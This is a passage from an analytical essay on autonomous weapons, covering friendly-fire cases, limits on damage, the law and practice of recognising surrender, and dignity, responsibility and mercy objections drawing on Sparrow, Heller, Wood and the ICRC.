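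Trsek (2014), a US Air Force pilot who draws on Arkin, tested the argument on two real shootdowns in *Cutting the Cord*. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a radar aircraft knew that the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the pilots. The helicopters' transponders had the wrong code for the area, and another identification signal got through once and then failed. The pilots flew past to look at the Black Hawks, which had external fuel tanks, and mistook them for Soviet-made Hinds with weapons pods. The rules required the pilots to contact the airborne commander before firing, but they did not.

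Trsek concedes that a machine might also have confused the two helicopters. But it would have compared them with a database of images, and its commanders could have set a confidence level below which it would not shoot. It also would not have skipped a step in the rules.

In the other case, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing 290 civilians. The cruiser's captain was fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than four minutes to decide whether the aircraft was an attacking F-14. Crew members gave conflicting reports about whether it was climbing or descending, but the ship's system recorded a steady climb, and nobody had detected a targeting radar. The system's data were right and people under stress misread them, which is the kind of failure we would expect from Arkin's argument.

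In the Patriot cases, the software misclassified a target, and being calm would not have corrected the error. A confidence threshold would have helped only if the software had given the classification a low confidence score. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Newer networks may not fail on those images, but a threshold still cannot stop mistakes made with high confidence.

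A threshold might have prevented the shooting in Ramos's case. He had no positive evidence of who was moving, and a machine that required such evidence would have held fire. It would also have held fire if the figures had been the enemy fighters hunting his platoon, so an army under fire may be tempted to lower the threshold.

CNA cites a study of air strikes in Afghanistan which found that remotely piloted drones caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. The study attributed this to the process around the drones, including a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. The finding weakens the assumption that clearer pictures lead to fewer mistakes, but it is not evidence against machine judgement, because people chose the targets.

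Software can also reduce friendly fire by showing soldiers the positions of friendly forces on a screen, while leaving the choice of target to them. A RAND Corporation study examined 18 cases in which vehicles hit their own side in mock battles at a US Army training centre. Half would not have happened if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was, and another third if the shooter had known the positions of individual friendly vehicles.

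Trsek argued for using autonomous weapons only against "things, not people". He recommended them for air combat and for strikes on targets that planners had already approved, and wrote that machines were not ready to tell fighters from civilians. He also warned that an error in how programmers encoded the rules could have widespread effects. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2014, but his examples come from settings with far fewer objects to confuse than a trench line.

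### Limiting the damage

Scharre and CNA both accept that some mistakes will happen, but they concentrate on different stages. Scharre starts from "damage potential", his term for the harm a failing weapon could do before somebody stops it. This grows with the size of the warhead, the number of shots, the area the weapon can reach and the time until a person can intervene. An anti-radar missile with a faulty seeker has little opportunity to find a wrong target if it flies for less than five minutes towards a known radar, while a loitering munition with the same fault has more than two and a half hours to find one.

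His main remedy is to have a person approve each attack, or at least be able to halt the weapon. In both Patriot cases, people failed to prevent the first mistake but stopped the batteries before they made many more. Where communication links may fail, he wants armies to decide beforehand what the weapon will do without them. It could attack only targets a person has already approved, attack those and also defend itself, or keep choosing new targets. Because all copies of a weapon can share the same error, he also wants armies to add up the damage that all the copies in use at once could do.

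In 2016 Scharre called the military value of fully autonomous anti-personnel weapons "questionable, at best", partly because people on foot move slowly. The shortage of communication links and pilots in Ukraine has weakened that argument. It has also shown that his remedy, human intervention, is hard to apply, because armies most want autonomy where nobody can intervene.

They could still limit how many drones they launch before checking the results. In the example of the shared fault, launching ten at a time and stopping after a bad batch would cut the worst outcome from 100 attacks to ten, and the expected number from 1 to 0.1. But this works only if somebody sees what the first ten did before the next ten are launched. According to Kokhanovskyy, the people who launched the drones near Bakhmut had no video and sent piloted drones to look only afterwards.

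CNA thinks diplomats pay too much attention to the moment of firing. It would rather build a "safety net" from planning, training, testing and policy, and would allow autonomous weapons first in settings where targets are easy to tell apart. It points out that in the F/A-18 case, planners could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the battery's crew could have consulted a headquarters with more information. Its best evidence comes from Afghanistan after 2009, where international forces began to study normal daily life before an operation and to place snipers in advance, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under fire. These forces then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to their missions, though other changes in the war may have contributed.

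For an autonomous weapon, most of these safeguards have to be in place before launch. Lewis adds that testers should check what happens when the weapon cannot communicate, because armies often correct misunderstandings by continuing to talk to each other. He also wants operators to practise with the real system and see how well it performs, so that their trust in it matches its performance.

### What a fair comparison would measure

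CNA proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. The result would depend heavily on the denominator. The Gulf War's 24 per cent is the share of American combat deaths that Americans caused. The 0.25 to 16.7 per cent in the previous section's worked example is the share of friends among all the people a weapon attacks. Someone who compared 24 per cent with 0.25 per cent might wrongly conclude that the machine was almost a hundred times safer.

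A closer human equivalent is the number of Americans, 35, as a share of everyone American forces killed. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate of 20,000 or more enemy dead, which makes that share about 0.17 per cent. By this measure, the imaginary weapon does slightly worse than the soldiers of 1991 even in its best case. The comparison is still imperfect, because many of the Iraqis died in air strikes far from any American troops.

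A fair test would therefore put soldiers and autonomous weapons in the same places, against similar enemies and with the same share of friendly forces nearby. It would record how many friendly forces each encountered and how many it attacked. It would also count the enemies each let pass and the friendly soldiers who died as a result; otherwise a weapon that never fired would score best. Because weapons running the same software can all make the same error, the test should report the worst day as well as the average. The soldiers should have the best software aids available, since an army that can build a good autonomous weapon can also give its recognition software to a person.

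Troops might not accept a machine even if it matched soldiers on all of this. Lewis notes that people forgive other people's breaches of trust more readily than a machine's, so the machine may have to do better than soldiers before troops will rely on it.

The data would be hard to collect because a drone without a link may leave no record of what its camera picked up. Kokhanovskyy's account, for instance, does not include the number of Ukrainian soldiers who came within view of the drones' cameras.

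## Surrendering, wounded and medical soldiers

An army has a self-interested reason to avoid shooting its own soldiers, but an enemy soldier who has surrendered or lies wounded has to rely on the law and on his attacker recognizing his state.

### Who is out of combat

The main rules for wars between states are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 41 forbids an attack on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of combat. A soldier is out of combat if he is in the enemy's power, if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or if wounds or sickness have left him unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

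A wound alone therefore does not protect a soldier from attack. A man with a shattered leg who keeps firing is a lawful target until he stops or passes out. Lawyers disagree about whether a soldier who is unhurt but has no means of fighting back is a lawful target. A 1987 ICRC commentary treats a defenceless enemy as out of combat whether or not he has laid down his arms. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood rejects that reading because an unarmed man can still kill and can choose to go on fighting. The dispute matters for drones because they often catch soldiers in the open who have nothing that can reach the drone.

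Article 40 forbids denying quarter, which means ordering that there be no survivors or fighting on that basis. Article 42 protects an airman who parachutes from a stricken aircraft, and requires the enemy to give him a chance to surrender when he lands. It does not protect paratroopers, although a camera would also show them as people under parachutes.

Under Article 43, medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are not combatants. Article 24 of the First Geneva Convention (1949) requires armies in all circumstances to respect and protect chaplains and medics who do only medical work. Article 22 lets medical staff carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A medic may therefore carry a rifle and wear the same uniform as a rifleman, differing only in his armband and what he is doing.

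Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol requires attackers to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian or has special protection, as medics do. Article 41 has much the same effect when a soldier surrenders during an attack. The ICRC concludes from the duty to cancel that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own.

### Recognising a surrender

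No treaty lists the signs of surrender. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) reports that many military manuals accept laying down weapons and raising the hands. A soldier taken by surprise who raises his hands while still carrying his weapon also counts as surrendering.

States disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France are among those that treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender, and Argentine fire killed them. The Argentines who fired may not have known about the flag.

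Some movements are ambiguous even at close range. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down his weapon to surrender and one about to shoulder it could look similar to a sensor. People also find such movements hard to interpret. In Budapest in 1956, a fellow insurgent told Tamás Kaszás to hand over his gun to the officers facing them. Kaszás argued, then drew a pistol from his coat pocket, and the officers ordered their men to fire. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights found that he had not clearly signalled surrender, but it described his intentions in drawing the gun as unknown.

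The meaning of a soldier's actions often depends on what happened earlier. Jasutis and colleagues set soldiers an exercise in which 40 enemies lay down their weapons and walk towards a trench. At 50 metres, 20 of them start running. They may be attacking or fleeing their own side's fire, and it matters whether anyone had told them to walk slowly. A drone that arrived as they started to run would have no record of any such instruction.

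A surrender can also be a trick. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender or to be disabled by wounds, which is a form of perfidy. In 2003, Iraqis who pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes, and American soldiers then became much quicker to shoot Iraqis who did not follow the expected procedure. In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters pretended to surrender to carry out a mass suicide attack.

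The small attack drone in the earlier example, flying at 60 kilometres an hour with a wide-angle camera, could identify a person only about two seconds before impact, which is roughly how long a soldier needs to drop a rifle and raise his hands.

Surrendering probably also makes a soldier easier to detect. He leaves cover and stands up, and the aerial detectors described earlier performed better on upright people than on people in other postures. A weapon whose target profile was any human figure might therefore attack a soldier walking out with his hands up but miss one lying in ambush.

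### Surrender from a vehicle

A tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches, and standing on or beside the tank. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, thinks a machine could plausibly learn to recognise this. The signs are large and fairly standard, and they take longer than raising one's hands.

An autonomous weapon that targets tanks can still kill soldiers who have surrendered, because their tank still matches its target profile. A weapon that did not check the hatches and turret for signs of surrender would kill the crew standing on the tank. But unlike an infantryman whose own body matches the target profile, the crew can move far enough away for the weapon to destroy the tank without harming them.

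### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues that surrender is valuable because it saves the lives of soldiers who give up and of enemies who would otherwise have died fighting them. Attacking someone who has surrendered is a serious wrong, so a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may be wrong to use.

For the sake of argument, he grants that machines can sometimes distinguish military from civilian targets accurately. But he argues that recognising surrender is harder, for two reasons. The machine has to perceive what people are doing as well as what they are. It also has to recognise the intention to surrender, because the signs vary too much between countries and kinds of unit for a fixed list of gestures to be enough.

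Sparrow identifies three intentions in a surrender. The soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, he intends the enemy to notice this, and he intends to make it so plain that failing to notice would be negligent. The third intention is needed because a sincere signal of surrender changes the soldier's status by itself, somewhat as saying "I promise" creates a promise.

Perfidy makes the task even harder. Soldiers could fool a machine that spared everyone with raised hands by putting their hands up when it approached and picking up their rifles when it left. Even sincere surrenders could undermine the practice of surrender, because most such weapons cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks soldiers whom nobody collects may take up arms again after a reasonable time. If that happened often, armies might start treating every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would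 be disastrous.

How reliable the machine has to be depends on one's ethics. If the number of people wrongly killed is what matters, the machine need only do as well as real soldiers do in battle. Those who believe that a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should demand that it do at least as well as a soldier who makes every reasonable effort to check, and perhaps that it be nearly perfect. Sparrow does not choose between these standards, but in 2015 he doubted that machines would soon meet even the lowest of them in every setting.

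He does not conclude that such weapons are always wrong. A weapon is on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that its user is already watching. He compares this to a torpedo, which can run for up to 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders after the launch, its sinking is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired had checked the target beforehand.

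A weapon on a "long leash" searches a wide area or waits a long time, and nobody looks at the particular person before it attacks. Sparrow raises two objections to using such a weapon if it cannot recognise surrender. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person under attack, so a low average risk would not satisfy it. Second, the user may be denying quarter, if that rule requires armies to preserve the enemy's chance to surrender and not just to avoid removing it deliberately. Sparrow says he remains "conflicted".

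His argument about perception has weakened since 2015, because software has become much better at recognising posture and interpreting scenes. But the question is still far from settled, since general-purpose models marked surrendering soldiers as targets in Vals AI's test. His argument about intention has held up better, because sharper images would not show whether the men running towards the trench had been told to walk.

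### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC reaches a stricter conclusion, and its argument depends less on what machines can detect. Its first premise is that a person must judge every possible strike when activating the weapon. This is feasible only if the targets' legal status is unlikely to change.

The next premise is that a person's status can change during combat. A soldier may surrender in ways that make sense only in context. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help, which an attacker might mistake for an assault. A general target profile is unlikely to cover all the signs that a person is protected. The ICRC proposes a ban partly for this reason.

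It also argues that a weapon unable to recognise a clear surrender or an obviously helpless person may, depending on how an army uses it, breach the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. The danger is greatest with swarms, because later drones could strike people wounded by earlier ones.

The premise about target profiles is the most open to challenge. The ICRC writes that only humans can reliably assess context, which is partly a factual claim about technology and could become less true. If it did, the commander would still have to make a judgement when activating the weapon, but could judge how reliably it recognises people who are out of combat. The ICRC would probably not accept this as a substitute for judging each case, but an army that already fires missiles on the basis of expected error rates might accept it.

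### Replies

Wood's most basic reply is that no weapon has ever had to recognise surrender. Rifles, shells and bombs cannot tell one person from another, and the law places that duty on the people who use them. A pilot strafing a trench from a fast jet cannot see which men his first pass has disabled. An infantryman clearing the same trench can, so the law expects more of him. Under the Rendulic rule, which comes from a trial of German officers after the Second World War, courts judge a commander by the information reasonably available to him when he decided.

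This is right about the jet and would also apply to an autonomous weapon that struck once from far away. It is less convincing for a small drone that searches a trench from a few metres up, because its camera collects much of what an infantryman would see. Wood says that the standard of care depends on a weapon's distance from the fighting and on its sensors. By that test, an army that sends a good camera close to a wounded man but gives nobody the chance to look at the picture has less excuse than the pilot.

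Autonomous weapons also differ from artillery in their effect on the wounded. A shell kills whoever is near where it lands, including wounded soldiers, but a weapon that searches for human figures may also find the people whom the shelling has left alive. Wood concedes in a footnote that weapons certain to kill every enemy would breach Article 40. He writes that autonomous weapons therefore "arguably" need at least minimal means of recognising people who are out of combat, unless an army uses them in a way that makes this unnecessary, such as for single strikes. Sending one explosive drone against a manned trench would pass his test, but sending a second wave over the same trench might not. His position here is closer to the ICRC's than the rest of his article suggests.

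A related reply is that a machine cannot take prisoners, so nobody can surrender to it. The US military's law-of-war manual gives this some support, since it counts an offer of surrender only if the other side can feasibly accept it. For example, if an anti-aircraft crew fires at one aircraft and raises its hands seconds before a second one attacks, the second pilot cannot land and take the crew prisoner. Jasutis and colleagues reject the feasibility condition because it does not appear in Article 41. That article requires captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. On this reading, which fits the text better, an attacker who recognises a surrender has to hold fire even if he cannot detain the person surrendering.

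Wood also answers Sparrow's point about intentions. He correctly notes that the law protects a soldier who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so a machine has to recognise an act, not understand the soldier's private thoughts. Wood believes machines can reliably recognise familiar patterns, such as laying down arms and raising the hands, and says that some existing weapons already do. His evidence is a claim about South Korean sentry guns, which are fixed and watch a border strip that people seldom cross, so it is weak support for the idea that a drone over a trench could do the same. His reading of the law also does not help with the white flag, the unconscious man or the soldier who raises his hands with a rifle slung over his shoulder.

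Human soldiers also often fail to spare people who surrender, sometimes deliberately. In 2001, the head of Sri Lanka's army said that the Tamil Tigers faked surrender so often that few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners, and Jasutis and colleagues report that soldiers shot Tigers on sight instead. In December 1944, German troops massacred surrendering American soldiers at Malmedy in Belgium.

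A machine has no wish for revenge. An army also loses much less when a machine is tricked, because a false surrender that would kill a Marine might destroy only a drone. This is a strong reason to expect that a well-designed machine could hold fire when unsure more often than frightened soldiers do. But its designers would have to build it to do so, and its commanders would have to accept that some enemies would exploit this and escape. Neither Sparrow nor Wood cites a test comparing soldiers with machines at recognising surrender.

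The reply I find most persuasive is that the duty falls mainly on the commander's choice of when and where to use the weapon. This reply is strongest when the weapon arrives soon after the commander has looked at the target. Suppose that during an assault one in 50 of the defenders still fighting is wounded or gives up each minute, and that nobody evacuates them. About 1 per cent of the defenders will have gone out of combat if the weapon arrives 30 seconds after the commander looks at the trench, and about 18 per cent if it arrives after ten minutes.

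Sparrow notes that the risk does not keep rising in proportion to time, because captors eventually take prisoners away. But where drones make evacuation too dangerous, the wounded may stay where they fell for much longer. A commander can therefore rely mostly on his own judgement when a weapon makes a short flight to a trench he has just observed, but much less when it searches all afternoon without a radio link.

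### Emblems, beacons and a person who confirms

One remedy is to make protected people recognisable to sensors. The first annex to Additional Protocol I already sets out light, radio and electronic signals alongside the red cross and red crescent, though largely for medical aircraft. Sparrow suggests that radio beacons could also identify hospital ships and some civilian buildings.

Such emblems suit medics, ambulances and hospitals because their status seldom changes within a day. A radio signal would also be easier to detect from the air than an armband. But it would reveal the medic's position to every enemy, including one who did not respect the rules, and an army might doubt the signal if the other side had abused it, which Article 38 forbids. Emblems and signals would not protect an ordinary rifleman who has just lost consciousness.

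Sparrow also considers a "surrender beacon", a device that sends an internationally agreed signal when a soldier switches it on. Unlike the devices that identify friendly troops, it could stay silent until needed, so carrying it would not give away the soldier's position. He finds the idea plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, less so for every infantryman, and "wildly implausible" for insurgents.

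The bigger difficulty is legal. An autonomous weapon would still have to recognise other ways of surrendering unless the beacon became the only valid one. In that case, a soldier with a broken beacon could stand in the open with his hands up and remain a lawful target. Sparrow leaves open whether that would be acceptable. That rule would be hard to reconcile with Article 41, which protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender and does not specify the means. A beacon would work better as an extra signal that always stopped an attack, with its absence never taken as evidence that a soldier was not surrendering.

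Armies could also limit the weapon to attacking soldiers who are firing. These soldiers have plainly not surrendered, so the limit would avoid most mistakes of this kind. But Sparrow points out that enemies would soon learn to stop shooting when the weapon came near, which they would be entitled to do. He prefers to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as air combat and attacks on submarines or armoured vehicles. This would rule out most uses against infantry.

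The remaining option is to have a person confirm every attack. A weapon that requested confirmation only in uncertain cases could still attack people whose surrender it had failed to detect. Confirmation requires a working link and enough time to look, and a weapon that always needed it would no longer be autonomous. For soldiers who are out of combat, it is still the best of these remedies because a person can understand a gesture that the weapon was not programmed to recognize, although a hurried or vengeful operator can still make the wrong decision.

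### Surrenders to drones in Ukraine

Soldiers have already surrendered to unmanned machines, but people were controlling those machines remotely. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench used hand signals to surrender to a Ukrainian drone overhead. Its operators held their fire, sent him a note telling him to follow a drone, and led him to Ukrainian positions, The Wall Street Journal reported. In 2026, Russian soldiers surrendered when Ukrainian forces took a position using only drones and ground robots, which were also remotely controlled.

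Ukraine has also tried to arrange surrenders in advance. Jasutis and colleagues describe its "I Want to Live" project, which flew drones over Russian-held areas to broadcast a recorded invitation to surrender through loudspeakers. A soldier who wanted to accept had to contact a hotline, where an operator took his details and passed them to the state bodies and special military units involved. Staff assessed each case individually, taking into account the man's age, origin and military experience.

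The hotline avoids much of the difficulty of recognising a surrender, because the soldier tells a person that he wants to surrender before anyone has to interpret his movements. It does not help a soldier who decides to surrender when a drone is already above him. The soldier near Bakhmut had no agreed signal for surrendering to a drone, and he lived because the operators worked out what he meant and found a way to answer him.

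## The moral objections to letting a machine kill a soldier

Better software would reduce most of the difficulties described so far. But many opponents would still want to forbid an anti-personnel autonomous weapon even if perfect software made it attack only enemy soldiers and spare everyone who was out of combat.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) separates objections that depend on the limits of technology from those that would apply even to a flawless machine. A deontological objection is that an act is wrong whatever its results, while a consequentialist objection is based on the results, such as the number of civilians killed. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), advise opponents to lead with human dignity rather than the principle of distinction, because an objection based on dignity is less open to "technological fixes". Arguments about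 responsibility and mercy may also hold however good the machine becomes.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, held that the decision to kill is so grave that a human should make it afresh each time. He thought a machine could not do justice to that decision, even if it was more accurate than a person. In 2016 he told diplomats that a machine's targets become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Kevin Jon Heller quotes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that there is no fixed scale for weighing lives against military aims, and that a human has to do the weighing because it is itself a moral judgement.

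The ICRC argues more generally that it matters how a person is killed as well as whether he is, including how the decision was made, even when he is a lawful target. Stop Killer Robots calls the wrong "digital dehumanisation", by which it means turning people into data and using that data to make decisions that harm them.

The law lets an enemy kill a soldier in his sleep, from any distance, without considering him as a person, so an obvious reply is that soldiers have no such protection. Although killing a soldier is not in itself a legal wrong, that does not make every way of killing him acceptable. States have banned poison gas and blinding lasers, partly to protect soldiers whom the enemy was free to shoot.

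But those bans concern what a weapon does to the body, and a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a machine aimed it. The ban on perfidy is a closer precedent because it forbids killing a soldier by pretending to surrender, even though the physical harm is the same as in a lawful killing. Yet that ban also has the practical purpose of keeping real surrenders believable. The existing limits on killing soldiers therefore don't establish the dignity objection, although the fact that soldiers may lawfully be attacked doesn't defeat it.

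Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, makes the stronger reply that the objection would condemn much of ordinary warfare. If it violates a soldier's dignity to be killed by someone who did not know he was there, armies have been violating it for generations. Artillery fires barrages to fill an area, and infantry shoot at suspected positions to see whether anyone shoots back. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people below. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, pursues any submarine it finds within range.

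Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept a comparison with landmines, and the ICRC itself makes it. But the campaign that led to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines focused mainly on the civilians they killed and maimed, so the treaty is weak evidence that states saw mines as an affront to soldiers.

Artillery shells are harder for defenders of the dignity argument to explain. They could answer that a gunner at least decides that a particular spot should be hit now, while the officer who launches an autonomous weapon decides only that anyone of a certain description, somewhere in a square kilometre during the next twenty minutes, should die. Human judgement is more closely involved in the gunner's attack, but the difference is one of degree, and a barrage on an unseen trench is more like an autonomous attack than like a sniper's shot.

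Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tries to define the difference more exactly. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel to argue that even in war we owe our enemies respect for their humanity, and that autonomous weapons fail to show it. He admits that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool that an officer uses to kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention.

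Conventions of this kind can still matter. Nearly everyone regards mutilating a dead enemy as an expression of contempt, even though it causes him no pain. Sparrow thinks that what we express in how we treat enemies is important enough to support a ban, although he concedes that the case for calling these weapons "evil in themselves" is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed. A reply to him, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that there is no real moral difference between these weapons and accepted ones.

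An argument from convention also requires people to share the convention. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that China's written submissions to the UN expert group included essentially all the objections in the ICRC's report except dignity. It adds that violations of dignity would often be invisible, because someone looking at a crater cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

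Invisibility is a bigger problem for the version of the objection about the victim's experience. Some writers argue that people suffer more when they know that a machine may kill them. Heller replies that the evidence comes from people living under remotely piloted drones, so it shows a fear of drones, not of autonomy. He adds that some victims might prefer a machine, since it would not hate them or ignore their pleas, and might kill more cleanly. The last point is optimistic, because the drones that have come closest to hunting soldiers by themselves carry explosives, which often wound before they kill.

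### Who answers for a dead patrol

The argument about responsibility is mostly about mistakes, so we again have to assume a machine that makes them. Suppose a captain launches an autonomous drone at a wood where his map shows no friendly troops. Four soldiers from his own side are sheltering there, lost and covered in mud. The software labels them as enemies, and the drone kills two of them.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) starts from the principle that an army may fight only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He wrote this about enemies, but the families of the two dead soldiers have at least as good a claim to know.

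He considers three candidates for blame. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on that risk when it used the system anyway. And if the machine learns from experience, it may do things that the programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

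Armies usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He argues that once a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would take the blame for a choice he did not make.

The machine is the only remaining candidate for blame, but blame implies the possibility of punishment, and only something that can suffer can be punished. A machine that suffered as people do would deserve the same concern as a human soldier, so there would be no point in sending it to die in a soldier's place. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but cannot fully answer for what they do. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

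Much of this does not apply to the captain's drone. Sparrow had in mind future machines with something like beliefs and desires that they could revise themselves. He wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone that compares camera images with a fixed model is much closer to those weapons, so by his reasoning the army can hold the captain responsible.

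The usual legal reply to Sparrow appeals to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable if they knew, or should have known, about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues that this doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it concerns crimes, and a machine has no mental state that could make its act criminal. The commander may also be unable to foresee what the machine will do, or to stop it if communications have failed.

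Heller agrees that a commander cannot be liable for a machine's "crimes", but argues that the doctrine still covers the people who program and operate it. Critics worry that so many people help make and use such a weapon that nobody could identify the guilty one. Heller answers with the *Orić* case, in which a UN tribunal held that prosecutors need not name the individual culprit if they can show that he belonged to a group under the commander's control. He also imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who launched it may not have known of the flaw, but a programmer who did could be guilty of aiding a war crime. Schulzke likewise argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem.

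Command responsibility in this legal sense would not cover the patrol's deaths, because killing one's own soldiers by mistake is not ordinarily a war crime. Military discipline can still punish negligence. If the captain had read reports that the software failed on muddy uniforms, he is to blame for launching the drone. If his headquarters had the reports and kept them from him, headquarters is to blame. If the manufacturer concealed the fault, the manufacturer is to blame. But perhaps nobody could have known about the fault, in which case nobody is to blame.

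Heller thinks the last possibility proves little, because the same gap in accountability exists when human soldiers make mistakes. A soldier who destroys an ambulance that he honestly believes is a tank has committed no war crime, however careless he was. On this view, the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than soldiers do.

The comparison is fair for criminal law, but people want more from accountability than convictions. A sentry who shoots a comrade can explain what he thought he saw. His army can discipline or retrain him even if he committed no crime, and he can face the family. The ICRC distinguishes the cause of a killing from a reason for it. The two men were killed because they matched the target profile, which is a cause but not a reason. Only the captain had a reason, and it concerned the wood rather than the two men.

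So the captain is still responsible, but for the decision to launch rather than for each target the machine selects. This can be fair to him if he knew the error rate, had the right to refuse and chose to launch. But if his superiors ordered him to use a weapon that nobody had explained to him, Sparrow's complaint on his behalf is a good one.

Lack of evidence may be a bigger obstacle to holding someone responsible than any question of principle. Heller expects digital records to show who gave which instructions, but a drone without a radio link may leave none. Lawsuits may not produce answers either. Human Rights Watch notes that the US government is presumptively immune from civil suits, and that its contractors are immune if they built the weapon to the government's specifications without deliberately misleading the military. The army has its own reasons to find out what happened to the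 patrol, but much less reason to investigate when the dead are enemies it should have spared.

### The freedom not to shoot

The third argument concerns lawful killings. A soldier who has an enemy in his sights may decide not to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile. In its 2021 position, which Heller quotes, the ICRC calls what is lost "restraint", the human ability to decide against force even when the law permits it. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus calls it the freedom not to pull the trigger. Heyns thought the most offensive part of dying by machine was the loss of all hope of mercy.

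The philosopher Michael Walzer gives a well-known example from Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather so much that he had forgotten he was exposed. They argued about whether to kill him, then frightened him away. Their sergeant objected that they should have shot the man, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

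Heller sides with the sergeant because the German might have gone on to kill British soldiers or murder prisoners, and the men who spared him could not know whether he would. Heller also argues that mercy is harmless to an army only while it is rare. If enough soldiers refused to shoot, their side would lose, which would be bad if it was defending itself against aggression. He says mercy is already rare, citing figures from Vietnam according to which about 90 per cent of soldiers shot at the enemy.

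That figure does not measure mercy, because a man who fires during an attack may still spare an enemy he finds sunbathing. An army that uses autonomous weapons therefore denies its enemies a chance of being spared. This is a loss to them, but nobody has a right to mercy, so it is hard to say that the army wrongs them.

Heller's other reply is that the argument is based on an outdated idea of war. A bomber crew has no chance to show compassion, and a drone pilot on another continent sees little more than "moving smudges". This was a reasonable description of large military drones, but pilots of the small drones used in Ukraine often see a soldier's face and hands in the last seconds before a strike. The operators who let a Russian soldier surrender near Bakhmut had such a view. The law required them to spare him, so this was not mercy in the strict sense, but operators with the same view could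 also spare a soldier whom the law allows them to kill. Giving the drone an autonomous mode would remove that opportunity.

Some philosophers argue that a machine cannot refuse an immoral order the way a soldier might. Heller responds that programmers could build the laws of war into the weapon so that no single commander could override them. Arkin, for example, has proposed requiring two people's permission to change the weapon's permanent rules. Heller also observes that soldiers seem to carry out illegal orders far more often than they refuse them.

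The safeguard is useful against a rogue captain, but the army holds both keys, and a government that wanted to take no prisoners could remove the rule from every drone in a single update. To get the same result from human soldiers, it would have to persuade or frighten thousands of them, and some would refuse or talk. This argument is better than the one about the German at Anzio because it does not depend on sparing people an army may lawfully kill, though it does assume that the government might want to break the law.

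### Heller's case against the idealised soldier

Heller argues that the critics who raise these objections all compare machines with a soldier who does not exist. This imaginary soldier sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger under control, and reliably does what he has decided to do.

His evidence is mostly psychological. In laboratory tests, participants who had to decide quickly whether to shoot a man holding an object wrongly chose to shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Students who held a gun were more likely to think other people were holding guns. When Patriot operators received conflicting information about an aircraft, their decisions depended on which information came first.

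Exhaustion makes soldiers' judgement worse. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Heller also describes an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military was expecting a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model as the one it hit. The investigating general blamed confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes.

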